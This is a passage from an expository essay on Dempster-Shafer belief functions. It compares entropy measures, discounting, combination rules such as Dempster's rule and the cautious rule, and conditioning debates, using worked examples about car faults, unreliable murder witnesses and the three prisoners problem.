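Smets admitted that minimal commitment doesn't always pick out one belief function, and suggested using measures of information in such cases. The ideal measure would rise whenever commitment fell, so that maximising it would give the least committed belief function if there was one. It would also equal Shannon's entropy for ordinary probability distributions. *Combination of interval-valued belief structures based on belief entropy* (2020) lists ten candidate formulas.

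Smets's own measure of information, from 1983, is the sum of −log q(A) over all non-empty sets. It is 0 for the vacuous belief function and grows as commonalities fall, so the rule would be to minimise it. Combining independent pieces of evidence multiplies their commonalities, so their values on this measure add. But the measure is infinite whenever the whole frame has no mass, as with every probability distribution over two or more possibilities.

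Smets's measure also fails on the three pairs. Its minimum puts 1/4 on each single part and 1/4 on the frame, which gives each pair a plausibility of 3/4. The average that Moral and de Campos proposed gives each pair 5/6 and leaves each single part at the same 1/2. By Smets's own definition, the minimum is therefore more committed than the average, which was an available alternative.

George Klir and his colleagues wanted to measure nonspecificity and conflict together. Nonspecificity is the average of log₂|A| weighted by mass, and conflict is the extent to which masses support sets that exclude one another. Klir and Mark Wierman later required any such total to equal Shannon's entropy for a probability distribution, and log₂|A| when all the mass is on one set A. *Toward a Characterization of Uncertainty Measure for the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2013) derives both properties from eight more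 basic requirements.

Together, these two properties rule out the ideal measure in cases of total ignorance. With three possibilities, the vacuous belief function and the uniform distribution both score 1.585 bits, so maximising the measure doesn't distinguish between the two rules in the case where they differ most.

*Deng entropy* avoids the tie by giving large sets a bonus. *Maximum Entropy of Random Permutation Set* (2022) gives the formula:

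$$H_D(m)=-\sum_{A\neq\emptyset} m(A)\log_2\frac{m(A)}{2^{|A|}-1}$$

The vacuous function now has higher entropy than the uniform distribution, but neither has the maximum. For three possibilities, the maximum puts 1/19 on each single possibility, 3/19 on each pair and 7/19 on the frame, according to *Multifractal of mass function* (2021). Someone with no evidence would therefore hold a belief of 5/19 in each pair. For the original car report, maximising Deng entropy would split the 0.5 for "battery or cable" into 0.1 on the battery, 0.1 on the cable and 0.3 on the pair, so the owner would hold a belief in the battery that the mechanic never expressed. Maximising Deng entropy therefore does not work as a version of minimal commitment. *Limit of the Maximum Random Permutation Set Entropy* (2024) reports that Deng entropy is still widely used despite criticism, in fields such as information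 fusion and pattern recognition.

Jiroušek and Shenoy (2016), in *Entropy of Belief Functions in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, hold that total ignorance is more uncertain than a fair lottery, so they drop the requirement that produces the tie. To calculate their entropy, they scale the plausibilities of the single possibilities to add up to 1, take the Shannon entropy of the result, and add nonspecificity. The total reaches its maximum of 2 log₂ n only at the vacuous belief function, which is the right answer when there is no evidence.

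It can still give the wrong answer for a partial report. Suppose there are four parts and the mechanic gives the alternator 0.9. Minimal commitment leaves the other 0.1 on the whole frame, and the entropy is 1.345 bits. Moving that 0.1 to the set of the other three parts makes the belief function more committed, since it lowers the alternator's plausibility from 1 to 0.9 and raises no other plausibility. The entropy still rises to 1.366 bits, because the scaled plausibilities become more even.

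Moral-García and Abellán (2020), in *Maximum of entropy for belief intervals under Evidence Theory*, say that this entropy is monotonic, meaning that it never falls when the credal set grows. The example contradicts this claim. Jiroušek and Shenoy's own list uses "monotonicity" for a weaker property, that the vacuous function's entropy grows with the size of the frame.

### Upper entropy

The highest entropy in the credal set is usually called *upper entropy*. It never decreases when the credal set grows, and Moral-García and Abellán find it the only measure that meets all six of their mathematical requirements. It is also the most direct link between the two rules, because finding it means applying maximum entropy to a belief function.

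A method from 1994 computes the maximum-entropy answer by finding the set with the highest belief per member, taking the largest set if there is a tie. It gives each member that amount of probability, removes the set, and repeats with the belief that remains. For the reports of 0.6 and 0.7, the battery alone has 0.3 per member, "battery or cable" has 0.35 and the whole frame has 0.333. The battery and the cable therefore get 0.35 each and the alternator gets the remaining 0.3, which matches the answer found above.

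Checking every set takes too long when there are many possibilities, and researchers long regarded the calculation as difficult. Moral-García and Abellán suggested keeping only the belief and plausibility of each single possibility, which makes the calculation easier but discards reports about larger sets. With masses of 0.8 on one pair and 0.2 on another, the true maximum-entropy distribution gives the first pair a probability of 0.8, while the shortcut gives it 0.6.

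Vu, Destercke and Pichon (2026), in *Upper Entropy for 2-Monotone Lower Probabilities*, showed that the exact calculation is easier than previously thought. For a belief function, they turn the search into a series of maximum-flow problems. Each problem is to find how much can flow through a network that links each possibility to the sets with mass that contain it. The number of problems grows only in proportion to the number of possibilities, so the total time is polynomial in the number of possibilities and of sets with mass. They also sped up the shortcut. In their tests it took about 0.3 seconds for ten million possibilities, where an older method took 13 to 25 seconds. González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, still object that upper entropy requires a machine-learning system to run an iterative solver for each prediction.

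The more basic problem is that upper entropy is too insensitive to choose between belief functions, however fast it is computed. In the car example, its value is the same whether or not the owner has heard from the mechanic.

Adding nonspecificity to upper entropy cures this, and Maeda and Ichihashi proposed that sum in the 1990s. Nonspecificity rises strictly whenever commitment falls, and it is 0 for every probability distribution, so the sum keeps Shannon's values where it should. The values for three possibilities, in bits, are:

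| Measure | Vacuous function | Uniform distribution | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonspecificity | 1.585 | 0 | 1.585 |
| Deng entropy | 2.807 | 1.585 | 4.248 |
| Jiroušek and Shenoy's entropy | 3.170 | 1.585 | 3.170 |
| Upper entropy | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Upper entropy plus nonspecificity | 3.170 | 1.585 | 3.170 |

Maximising the sum selects the least committed belief function whenever there is one. Jiroušek and Shenoy acknowledge that the sum has all five properties on their list. Unlike their own entropy, it is also subadditive, meaning that the uncertainty about two questions together never exceeds the total of the uncertainties about each. They reject it because it relies on credal sets, which don't combine the way belief functions do under Dempster's rule, the theory's standard method of pooling evidence. This objection has less force for a single partial report, where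 there is nothing to pool. *A new definition of entropy of belief functions in the Dempster–Shafer theory* (Jiroušek and Shenoy, 2018) leaves open whether any measure could satisfy all their demands together with subadditivity.

The sum does less well in the cases that need a tie-breaker. For the three pairs, it rules out the three corner solutions but leaves a range of others tied, including the average of the corner solutions. Once someone splits the cable into two, it selects solution 3, as minimum specificity does, and the probability of a faulty cable again rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

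## Witnesses who may be unreliable

So far the car owner has adopted the mechanic's opinions without considering how reliable the mechanic is. In an example from Smets, a witness to a murder testifies that the killer is male, and you believe to degree 0.7 that the witness is reliable. If the witness is reliable, the killer is male. An unreliable witness may be lying or may have seen a man who had nothing to do with the murder, so in that case you learn nothing about the killer from the testimony.

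Smets therefore assigns a mass of 0.7 to {male} and leaves the other 0.3 on {male, female}. The belief in "male" is 0.7. The belief in "female" is 0, with a plausibility of 0.3. A probability calculation also needs to know how likely the killer is to be male if the witness is unreliable. With a prior probability of 1/2, it gives

$$P(\text{male})=0.7\times 1+0.3\times 0.5=0.85$$

Maximum entropy gives the same answer if the frame combines "reliable or unreliable" with "male or female", because it divides the 0.3 equally.

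The extra 0.15 is the probability that the witness is unreliable and the killer is male. Smets calls the 0.7 the justified component of the probability and the 0.15 the random component. In his view, the random component would count only if some random process had picked the murderer from a population that was half male. He adds that a court may not infer a suspect's guilt from the fact that members of some group commit most crimes.

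A Bayesian can reply that base rates are evidence, which a detective should not ignore. If police records show that nine out of ten killers in the city are men, the probability that the killer is a man becomes 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97. The base rate matters even though murderers are not chosen at random. Patients aren't either, yet a doctor reading an imperfect test still needs to know how common the disease is. The rule about courts concerns what is fair to hold against a defendant, not what is likely.

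This is a good reply when there are records, but in the original example the prior of 1/2 comes only from listing two possibilities. If the police instead list four suspects, one man and three women, an even prior over them gives "male" a probability of 0.7 + 0.3/4 = 0.775. Smets's objection is therefore strong when the 1/2 represents ignorance and weak when it represents a known frequency. His pignistic probability for "male" is also 0.85, so he disagrees with the Bayesian here only about what to believe.

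### Discounting a source

*Discounting* means weakening a belief function to allow for doubts about its source. Denœux (2019), in *Methods for building belief functions*, derives it from minimal commitment.

We start with a conditional belief, that the killer is male if the witness is reliable. To combine this with the 0.7, we need an unconditional belief about both questions, on a frame of four possibilities. It has to turn back into the conditional belief when we assume that the witness is reliable. The set that carries the mass must therefore include "reliable, male" and exclude "reliable, female", which leaves four candidates:

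| Possibilities in the set | What it implies about an unreliable witness |
|---|---|
| reliable, male | The witness cannot be unreliable |
| reliable, male; unreliable, male | The killer is male anyway |
| reliable, male; unreliable, female | The killer is female |
| reliable, male; unreliable, male; unreliable, female | Nothing |

The last set is the largest, so it is the least committed choice. In general, the least committed extension of a conditional belief moves each mass to a larger set that also includes every possibility the condition rules out. Denœux's solution is least committed by specialisation, and therefore by plausibility and commonality too.

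The 0.7 for "reliable" overlaps with this set only at "reliable, male", so it supports "male". The 0.3 for "unreliable" overlaps with it at both unreliable cases, so it supports only "male or female". For any belief function m from a source that has probability α of being unreliable, the same steps give

$$m_\alpha(A)=(1-\alpha)\,m(A)\ \text{ for } A\neq\Omega,\qquad m_\alpha(\Omega)=(1-\alpha)\,m(\Omega)+\alpha$$

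If the witness were only 0.8 sure that the killer was male, your belief would be 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Cattaneo derives the same formula in *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources*, starting from a degree of belief that the source is reliable. The result is the same whether the remaining 0.3 is belief that the witness is unreliable or is not committed either way.

A witness's reliability can also depend on which answer is true. Suppose the witness is reliable to degree 0.9 if the killer is male but only 0.4 if the killer is female, perhaps because the witness tends to assume that figures in the dark are men. Under Denœux's extension of discounting to such cases, the testimony "male" supports a belief of only 0.4 that the killer is male. The 0.9 has no effect, because the testimony could be wrong only if the killer is female.

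### A second witness who agrees

A second witness, reliable to degree 0.6, also says that the killer is male. *Dempster's rule of combination* multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other, and assigns the product to the overlap of the two sets:

$$m(C)=\sum_{A\cap B=C} m_1(A)\,m_2(B)$$

Multiplying the two uncommitted masses leaves 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 uncommitted, so the belief in "male" rises to 0.88.

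Multiplying the masses assumes that the two witnesses' reliabilities are independent. That would be a mistake if the witnesses had compared stories before talking to the police. Without this assumption, the probability that both are reliable is unknown, so call it x. The probability that only the first is reliable is then 0.7 − x, the probability that only the second is reliable is 0.6 − x, and the probability that neither is reliable is x − 0.3. None of these can be negative, so x is between 0.3 and 0.6. The belief in "male" is 1.3 − x, which ranges from 0.7 to 1.

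| Both reliable | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | Belief in "male" | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.295 |
| 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.852 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 1 | 1.571 |

The entropy peaks where its slope is zero, which happens when x(x − 0.3) = (0.7 − x)(0.6 − x). The solution is x = 0.42, which equals 0.7 × 0.6, so maximum entropy produces independence even though we didn't assume it.

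In *Combination of Evidence Using the Principle of Minimum Information Gain*, Wong and Lingras (2013) show why this is true in general. They measure the information gained by combining two sources as the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy. This gain is never negative and is zero only when the sources are independent. The separate entropies are fixed, so maximising the joint entropy minimises the gain. The result matches Dempster's rule whenever the sources don't conflict.

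This justifies Dempster's rule only if hearing nothing about a connection between the witnesses is a good reason to treat them as unconnected. A defender can argue that choosing 0.88 favours neither extreme. But independence is a substantial claim about the witnesses, and if they compared stories, 0.88 overstates the case against the men on the suspect list.

The result also depends on the frame. If we include the killer's sex, the case where neither witness is reliable splits into two, so it can contribute more entropy. The maximum moves to x ≈ 0.455, and the probability that at least one witness is reliable falls to about 0.845. Maximum entropy makes the two reliabilities independent only when we apply it to them alone.

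### The cautious rule

Minimal commitment selects the first row of the table. Each value of x puts 1.3 − x on "male" and leaves the rest on "male or female", so the least committed result has the largest x, which gives a belief of 0.7 in "male". In this case, the second witness is reliable only when the first one is.

Denœux's *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions* (2007) turns this idea into a general rule, following a suggestion by Smets. If one reliable source says the truth is in A and another says it is in B, the truth must be in some set contained in both, and the largest such set is their overlap. By analogy, the combination of two belief functions should be at least as committed as each of them, and minimal commitment means choosing the least committed function that meets this condition.

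Minimal commitment works only if there is a single least committed candidate. Denœux gets one by ordering belief functions by their weights of evidence. A simple testimony puts mass 1 − w on one set and w on the whole frame. Its weight is w, so a low weight means strong evidence. Any belief function with some mass on the whole frame breaks down into simple pieces, with one weight w(A) for each set A other than the frame. One belief function is less committed than another in this ordering if none of its weights is lower and at least one is higher.

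A combination that is at least as committed as both sources can have no weight higher than either source's. The least committed candidate therefore takes the smaller of the two weights for every set, and Denœux proves that the result is always a genuine belief function. This is the *cautious rule*, and it differs from Dempster's rule only in what it does with the weights:

$$\text{Dempster: } w(A)=w_1(A)\,w_2(A)\qquad\quad \text{cautious: } w(A)=\min\{w_1(A),\,w_2(A)\}$$

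This is the version of Dempster's rule that keeps any mass on the empty set. The witnesses' weights on {male} are 0.3 and 0.4, and the belief in {male} is one minus the combined weight. Multiplying the weights gives 0.12 and a belief of 0.88, while taking the smaller weight gives 0.3 and a belief of 0.7.

The cautious rule is *idempotent*, meaning that combining a belief function with itself changes nothing. If the first witness repeats their testimony, the belief stays at 0.7. Treating the two statements as independent would raise it to 0.91.

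Smets describes a subtler kind of double counting, in which two people who report to you have relied on the same witness. Suppose three independent witnesses, each reliable to degree 0.5, all say "male". One detective hears the first and second, and another hears the second and third, so each believes "male" to degree 0.75. Combining these beliefs by Dempster's rule gives about 0.94, because it counts the second witness twice. Counting each witness once would give 0.875.

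The cautious rule gives 0.75, which avoids the double counting but gives no weight to the extra witness, even when the witnesses are independent and their agreement is strong evidence. If ten independent witnesses agree and each is reliable to degree 0.6, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.9999, while the cautious rule leaves it at 0.6.

### Witnesses who disagree

Now suppose the second witness says that the killer is female. The witnesses cannot both be reliable, but multiplying the masses assigns 0.42 to that case. This mass goes to the empty set because {male} and {female} do not overlap. The unnormalised version of Dempster's rule, which Smets uses, leaves it there as a measure of conflict. The original rule removes it and divides the other masses by 0.58. This gives 0.48 to "male", 0.31 to "female" and 0.21 to "male or female".

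The cautious rule gives the same result. For each set, it takes the smaller of the two sources' weights, and a source with no evidence for a set has a weight of 1 on it. Because the two testimonies concern different sets, taking the smaller weight is the same as multiplying the weights. The cautious rule was meant to avoid assuming independence, but when the witnesses contradict each other, it combines their testimonies as if they were independent.

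Cattaneo's rival rule picks the joint distribution with the least conflict among those that fit the two reliabilities, as in the table above. It breaks ties by choosing the highest nonspecificity. When the witnesses agree, there is no conflict, and the tie-breaker gives 0.7. When they disagree, the smallest possible conflict is x = 0.3, and normalising gives 0.57 for "male" and 0.43 for "female".

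Cattaneo aims to preserve as much as possible of each source's beliefs. But nothing is left on "male or female", so you would have to be certain that exactly one of the witnesses was reliable. *Idempotent Conjunctive Combination of Belief Functions* (Destercke and Dubois, 2011) makes a similar objection with another example, in which minimising conflict produces the most precise result available.

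Destercke and Dubois instead maximise expected cardinality, the average size of the sets that carry mass, weighted by that mass. This also gives 0.7 when the witnesses agree. When they disagree, the expected cardinality is (0.7 − x) + (0.6 − x) + 2(x − 0.3), which equals 0.7 for every x, so maximising it doesn't determine x.

Maximum entropy can also fail when the witnesses contradict each other. Wong and Lingras set the probability that both witnesses are reliable to zero and keep the original reliabilities fixed. Since the reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 add up to more than 1, no distribution fits, and they would have the investigator reassess the witnesses. With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, their method leaves beliefs of 0.5 in "male" and 0.4 in "female", whereas Dempster's normalised rule lowers them to 0.375 and 0.25. A credible witness who contradicts the first is surely a reason to trust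 the first less, but Wong and Lingras count such reductions against Dempster's rule.

### How cautious is the cautious rule?

The witnesses' beliefs are unusually simple. Denœux also works through a less simple case, which we can restate with two mechanics and the car. The table gives each mechanic's masses and the result of three rules:

| | Battery | Alternator or battery | Battery or cable | Any part |
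|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanic | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Second mechanic | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Cautious rule | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Maximum expected cardinality | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The cautious rule gives the battery more support than Dempster's rule does, and twice as much as the second mechanic gave it. Destercke and Dubois point out that their own result is less committed than the cautious rule's in the specialisation ordering, and that no joint distribution over the two sources yields the cautious result.

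The cause is a weight above 1. Two independent testimonies, one for each of the first mechanic's pairs, would overlap on the battery and give it a mass of 0.43. The first mechanic gives the battery no mass, so decomposing that testimony into simple pieces requires a weight of 1.75 on the battery to cancel the 0.43. Smets interpreted such a weight as a reason not to believe something. The cautious rule discards this reason because it takes the smaller of 1.75 and the second mechanic's 0.7.

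Even a second mechanic with no opinion would have this effect. The vacuous belief function, which represents having no opinion, has a weight of 1 on every set, so combining it with the first mechanic's beliefs replaces the weight of 1.75 with 1 and raises the owner's belief in the battery from 0 to 0.43.

Denœux acknowledges that the rule is cautious only within the narrow set of candidates that its ordering allows, but replies that most belief functions in practice come from pooling simple evidence and have no weights above 1. Restricting the candidates also makes the rule easy to calculate and *associative*, meaning that the result doesn't depend on how we group the sources. Cattaneo proves that no rule based on joint distributions can be both idempotent and associative. Destercke and Dubois conclude that there is no standard idempotent rule for belief functions in general, and that it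 may be better to keep a set of possible results when nobody knows how the sources are related.

### Minimal commitment also supports Dempster's rule

In *The Unnormalized Dempster’s Rule of Combination*, Pichon and Denœux (2010) consider all rules that combine weights one set at a time. They require that combining any belief function with the vacuous one, which represents a mechanic with no opinion, leaves it unchanged. The least committed of the rules that meet this requirement is the unnormalised version of Dempster's rule. The cautious rule is the least committed member of a different family, whose rules may change a belief function when they combine it with the vacuous one.

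No rule that works one weight at a time can be idempotent if combining evidence with ignorance must change nothing. Pichon and Denœux show that, under this requirement, the combined weight can never exceed the product of the two weights, because otherwise some combinations would not be belief functions. Combining a weight of 0.3 with itself must then give at most 0.09, so repeating the same evidence always strengthens it. Minimal commitment therefore supports either rule, depending on whether we require ignorance or repetition to change nothing.

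However, this conflict arises only because the rule has to work for every belief function, including those with weights above 1. The belief functions for the two witnesses who agree have no such weights, so taking the smaller weight meets both conditions and is less committed than multiplying. Justifying 0.88 over 0.7 therefore requires evidence that the witnesses are independent.

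## A murder with three suspects

None of the witnesses could rule out a suspect, because any of them might have been unreliable. When evidence that is certain rules out part of a set, whoever receives it has to decide what happens to the belief that supported the whole set. *The Transferable Belief Model* (Smets and Kennes, 1994) presents an invented murder case in which maximum entropy and the theory of belief functions give different answers.

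A crime boss has decided that one of three people in a waiting room, Peter, Paul or Mary, will kill Mr Jones. The boss throws a die to choose the killer's sex, with an even number for a woman and an odd number for a man. The judge knows this, but not how the die fell or how the boss would have chosen between the two men. The judge then learns that Peter was at the police station at the time of the murder. How strongly should the judge now believe that Mary is the killer?

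Smets and Kennes add that Peter was certain to go to the station if the boss didn't pick him, so he has the alibi exactly when he is innocent. The puzzle would be different if an officer who knew the killer had offered to name one innocent man, choosing at random if both were innocent. The officer would then name Peter every time Paul was guilty, but only half the time when Mary was. In that case, splitting the probability evenly between the men would leave Mary's at 1/2.

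### Moving the mass or splitting it

Before the alibi, the judge has a mass of 0.5 on {Mary} and 0.5 on {Peter, Paul}. The die supports "a man did it" to degree 0.5 but doesn't favour either man. *Dempster's rule of conditioning* moves each mass, undivided, to the part of its set that is still possible. When the alibi rules out Peter, the 0.5 on {Peter, Paul} moves to Paul, and Mary keeps her 0.5. The pignistic probabilities of Mary and Paul are also 0.5 each.

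Maximum entropy splits the men's half equally, giving Peter and Paul 0.25 each. When the alibi clears Peter, ordinary conditioning removes his share and scales up the others to add up to 1. Mary then has 0.5/0.75, or 2/3, and Paul has 1/3. If the boss chose evenly between the men, then in 1,000 such murders Mary would be the killer in 500 and each man in 250. Peter would have an alibi in 750 cases, and Mary would be guilty in 500 of those.

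A third approach is to keep the whole credal set and condition every distribution in it. Let x be the probability that the boss picks Paul if the die shows an odd number. Then

$$P(\text{Mary}\mid\text{Peter is innocent})=\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5x}=\frac{1}{1+x}$$

| If the die is odd, the boss picks | x | Mary | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter every time | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| either man equally often | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
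| Paul every time | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Mary's probability can therefore be anything from 0.5 to 1. Smets and Kennes get the numbers in the last row without assuming that the boss always picks Paul.

They concede that a Bayesian can hardly avoid the middle row. If Paul had been at the station instead of Peter, the odds on the killer's sex should presumably have been the same. That requires 1/(1 + x) to equal 1/(1 + (1 − x)), which is true only when x is 1/2. Dempster's rule meets this requirement without any value for x, because it moves the men's 0.5 to whichever man is left.

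### The proof from minimal commitment

Klawonn and Smets derive Dempster's conditioning from minimal commitment. Let C be the set of possibilities that remain, here {Paul, Mary}. They require that everything outside C end up with a plausibility of 0, and that learning move each mass only to subsets of the set it was on, which makes the new belief function a specialisation of the old one. They prove that Dempster's conditioning is the least committed change that meets both requirements.

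To see why, take the mass on any set A. It can move only to subsets of A, and those subsets must lie inside C, or else some excluded possibility would still be plausible. All of m(A) must therefore end up within A ∩ C. Now take any set D. The mass from A can add to the plausibility of D only if it lands on a set that overlaps D, which is impossible unless A ∩ C itself overlaps D. So the new plausibility has a ceiling:

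$$\mathrm{pl}'(D)\;\le\sum_{A\cap C\cap D\neq\emptyset} m(A)$$

Moving all of each m(A) to A ∩ C reaches this upper limit for every D at once, so no permitted change can give any set a higher plausibility. If A lies entirely outside C, its mass goes to the empty set, and Shafer's version of the rule then rescales the remaining masses.

Once Peter has an alibi, the 0.5 on {Peter, Paul} can go only to Paul or to the empty set. If the judge sent half of it to the empty set and rescaled, Mary would have 2/3 and Paul 1/3, as under maximum entropy. A Bayesian would call this correct, because half of the 0.5 was belief in Peter, which the alibi has refuted. For Smets, no part of the 0.5 ever supported Peter in particular, so the alibi refutes none of it.

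The proof depends heavily on the requirement that masses move only to subsets. A belief function with 0.5 on Mary and 0.5 on {Paul, Mary} also gives Peter a plausibility of 0, and it is less committed than Dempster's answer because it raises Mary's plausibility from 0.5 to 1 and lowers no other. It also gives Mary the same range as the credal set, 0.5 to 1. Klawonn and Smets exclude it because the mass on {Peter, Paul} would have to move to {Paul, Mary}, which is not a subset of {Peter, Paul}.

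Without some restriction of this kind, the least committed way to exclude Peter would be to put all the mass on {Paul, Mary} and discard the evidence from the die. But minimal commitment doesn't determine which restriction to use, so someone who thinks that an alibi for one man is evidence against a woman can reject the theorem's premise and still accept minimal commitment.

In *Assessing forensic evidence by computing belief functions*, Kerkvliet and Meester (2015) defend the conditioning rule for forensic problems as "very natural", but they avoid Dempster's more general rule of combination because it has been criticized.

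### One circuit or all of them

Smets defends the rule with his example of the machine with one faulty circuit, which is green if it came from the first factory and white or pink if it came from the second. Suppose the owner has a mass of 0.4 on the first factory and 0.6 on the second, and then hears one of two pieces of news:

- The second factory painted none of this machine's circuits pink.
- A sensor that can detect only pink shows that the failed circuit is not pink.

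Smets calls the response to the first kind of news *generic revision*, because the news concerns a whole population of circuits. He calls the response to the second kind *factual revision*, because that news concerns only the circuit that failed. In his theory, both revisions leave 0.4 on green and 0.6 on white.

A Bayesian agrees about the news from the factory. The owner's list of colours contained a mistake, so the owner should start again from the original 0.4 and 0.6 with two colours. But the Bayesian conditions on the sensor's "not pink" reading. Maximum entropy had divided the 0.6 into 0.3 for white and 0.3 for pink, so the probability of green rises to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. This makes the first factory the main suspect, although colour has nothing to do with failure.

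Smets sees no reason for the owner to change their mind about the factories. He accepts the Bayesian answer if someone draws a circuit at random and bets on its colour, but in this case nobody has drawn one.

The random draw seems less important than whether the owner knows how common pink is. If half of the second factory's circuits are pink, the sensor's report is real evidence however the circuit came to fail, because a faulty circuit from that factory would have set the sensor off half the time and one from the first factory never would. But if the owner has no idea how common pink is, the 0.57 comes only from the list of colours. With ten colours at the second factory instead of two, the same report would raise the probability of the first factory from 0.4 to only about 0.43.

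In a generic version of the murder, Peter is in hospital all week, so the boss could not have picked him, and everyone would give Mary 1/2. In the actual story, Peter was innocent but could have been the killer. Smets and Kennes reduce the whole dispute to whether this fact is relevant to a bet on the killer's sex. They disagree with Bayesians, who think it is.

### Narrower than the evidence allows

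After the alibi, the judge's belief that Mary is the murderer and its plausibility are both 0.5. If these numbers are read as bounds on a probability, the range is too narrow, because the credal set allows her probability to be as high as 1. Smets cites Henry Kyburg and Frans Voorbraak for the general point that Dempster's conditioning doesn't give the lowest probability obtained by conditioning every distribution in the credal set.

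Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A new approach to updating beliefs*, work that dates from 1989, propose using that lowest probability as the updated belief. They prove that the result is always a genuine belief function and give a formula for it. For news that the truth is in B, with bel(B) above 0,

$$\mathrm{bel}(A\mid B)=\frac{\mathrm{bel}(A\cap B)}{\mathrm{bel}(A\cap B)+\mathrm{pl}(\bar A\cap B)},\qquad \mathrm{pl}(A\mid B)=\frac{\mathrm{pl}(A\cap B)}{\mathrm{pl}(A\cap B)+\mathrm{bel}(\bar A\cap B)}$$

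where Ā contains everything outside A. For Mary, this gives a belief of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 and a plausibility of 0.5/(0.5 + 0) = 1. Paul gets a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.5. Dempster's interval always lies inside this one.

They also explain Dempster's narrower bounds, which would be right if whoever made the unknown choice had picked something consistent with the news whenever possible. In the murder case, the boss would pick Paul after every odd number, as in the last row of the table. Fagin and Halpern call updating this way "somewhat unnatural".

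Their main example is the three prisoners problem. The authorities have pardoned one of three prisoners, a, b and c, at random and will execute the other two. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name another prisoner who will die, and the jailer truthfully names b. If the jailer chooses at random whenever both b and c are to die, a's chance of survival is still 1/3. If the jailer's habits are unknown, a's chance can be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2.

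By symmetry, prisoner a's belief in surviving would also be 1/2 if the jailer had named c. Prisoner a therefore knows in advance that either answer will raise this belief from 1/3 to 1/2. This violates a version of Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which says that if you would believe something to at least a certain degree whether you learned that q is true or that q is false, you should already believe it to at least that degree. Fagin and Halpern's rule satisfies the principle.

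The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that the news should also change our beliefs about the chance device. Smets and Kennes discuss this objection using an example suggested by Yen-Teh Hsia. An officer picks one of three soldiers at random for guard duty. If picked, the first soldier goes to post 1 or 2, the second goes to any of the three posts, and the third always goes to post 2. An attacker sees that post 2 is empty, which rules out the third soldier. Dempster's rule leaves the other two equally credible.

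But if each soldier chooses evenly among his posts, the first would leave post 2 empty half the time and the second two-thirds of the time, so the probability that the officer picked the second soldier, given that post 2 is empty, is 4/7. The attacker's estimate for post 1 falls slightly, from a pignistic probability of 3/4 to 5/7. The die in the murder raises the same issue. Peter is sure to have an alibi after an even number, but after an odd number he has one only if the boss picks Paul. The alibi therefore makes an even number more likely, unless the boss always picks Paul.

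Laskey's *Belief in Belief Functions* (2013) traces such disagreements to a difference in what people condition on. Someone using a belief function does not condition on the parts of the evidence that have no specified probabilities. The die has a known probability but the boss's preference doesn't, so the judge never uses the alibi to reconsider how the die landed.

Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, interprets a degree of belief as the probability that the evidence is enough to prove something. The two values of 0.5 then make some sense, since an odd number together with the alibi proves that Paul did it, and an even number proves that Mary did. But Pearl questions whether this quantity is useful. An engineer diagnosing a circuit normally wants the probability that a component is faulty, not the probability that it must be faulty because no other explanation is left. Pearl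 concludes that beliefs updated in this way can't be a basis for rational decisions.

### Smets's reply

Smets answers that there is no unknown probability behind the judge's belief or the mechanic's 0.3, so the bounds have nothing to enclose. In *Practical Uses of Belief Functions*, he calls the comparison with probability bounds inappropriate because nobody had justified Dempster's conditioning for that purpose.

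Smets and Kennes replace the die with a deck of 52 cards, where red means Mary and black means a man. Asked how many of the cards would have made Paul the killer, someone working with probability bounds would answer "any number from 0 to 26". They reject this answer because no card has Paul's name on it, and every black card means only "a man". If the boss had marked some black cards "Paul" and others "Peter" in an unknown proportion, the bounds would apply, but that is a different problem.

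This is a good answer to anyone who treats the 0.5 as a bad estimate of an unknown chance, but it doesn't explain why the judge's belief in Mary should stay the same. If Peter had turned out to have no alibi, he would have been the killer and the belief in Mary would have fallen from 0.5 to 0. Since the alibi leaves it at 0.5, checking on Peter could only lower the belief in Mary. This seems wrong even without assuming a hidden probability.

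The disagreement gets worse with more suspects. Suppose ten men are in the waiting room, each with the same arrangement as Peter, and the judge checks their alibis one at a time. Under Dempster's rule, the belief that Mary is guilty stays at 0.5 while the judge clears nine of them, then jumps to 1 with the tenth. With an even split between the men, the probability that she is guilty rises with each alibi and reaches 10/11 after the ninth.

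Smets could reply that nobody knows how much the belief in Mary should rise. If the boss always picks Paul, it shouldn't rise at all, and a cautious judge shouldn't add support without justification. But by this standard, the judge's belief of 0.5 in Paul is also hard to justify, since the boss might just as well always pick Peter. Smets has to say that the die justified a belief of 0.5 in "a man", and that this belief passes to Paul because he is the only man left. The real disagreement is over whether belief can pass from a set to its last member like this.

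Fagin and Halpern's alternative also has drawbacks. Prisoner a begins with an exact chance of 1/3 and ends with a range from 0 to 1/2, whichever name the jailer gives. The result of their updates can depend on the order in which two pieces of news arrive, because storing only the upper and lower bounds discards information about how the probabilities are related. Dempster's conditioning gives the same result in either order.

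Conditioning every distribution can also leave no information. Smets and Kennes describe a temperature sensor that shows red for hot and blue for cold, but has a 20% chance of being broken, in which case its light is unrelated to the temperature. If nothing is known about the temperature beforehand, conditioning on a red light leaves the probability of "hot" anywhere between 0 and 1. Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.8 in "hot". An engineer would want to use a sensor that works 80% of the time, but the 0.8 could be badly misleading if what it measures were almost always cold.

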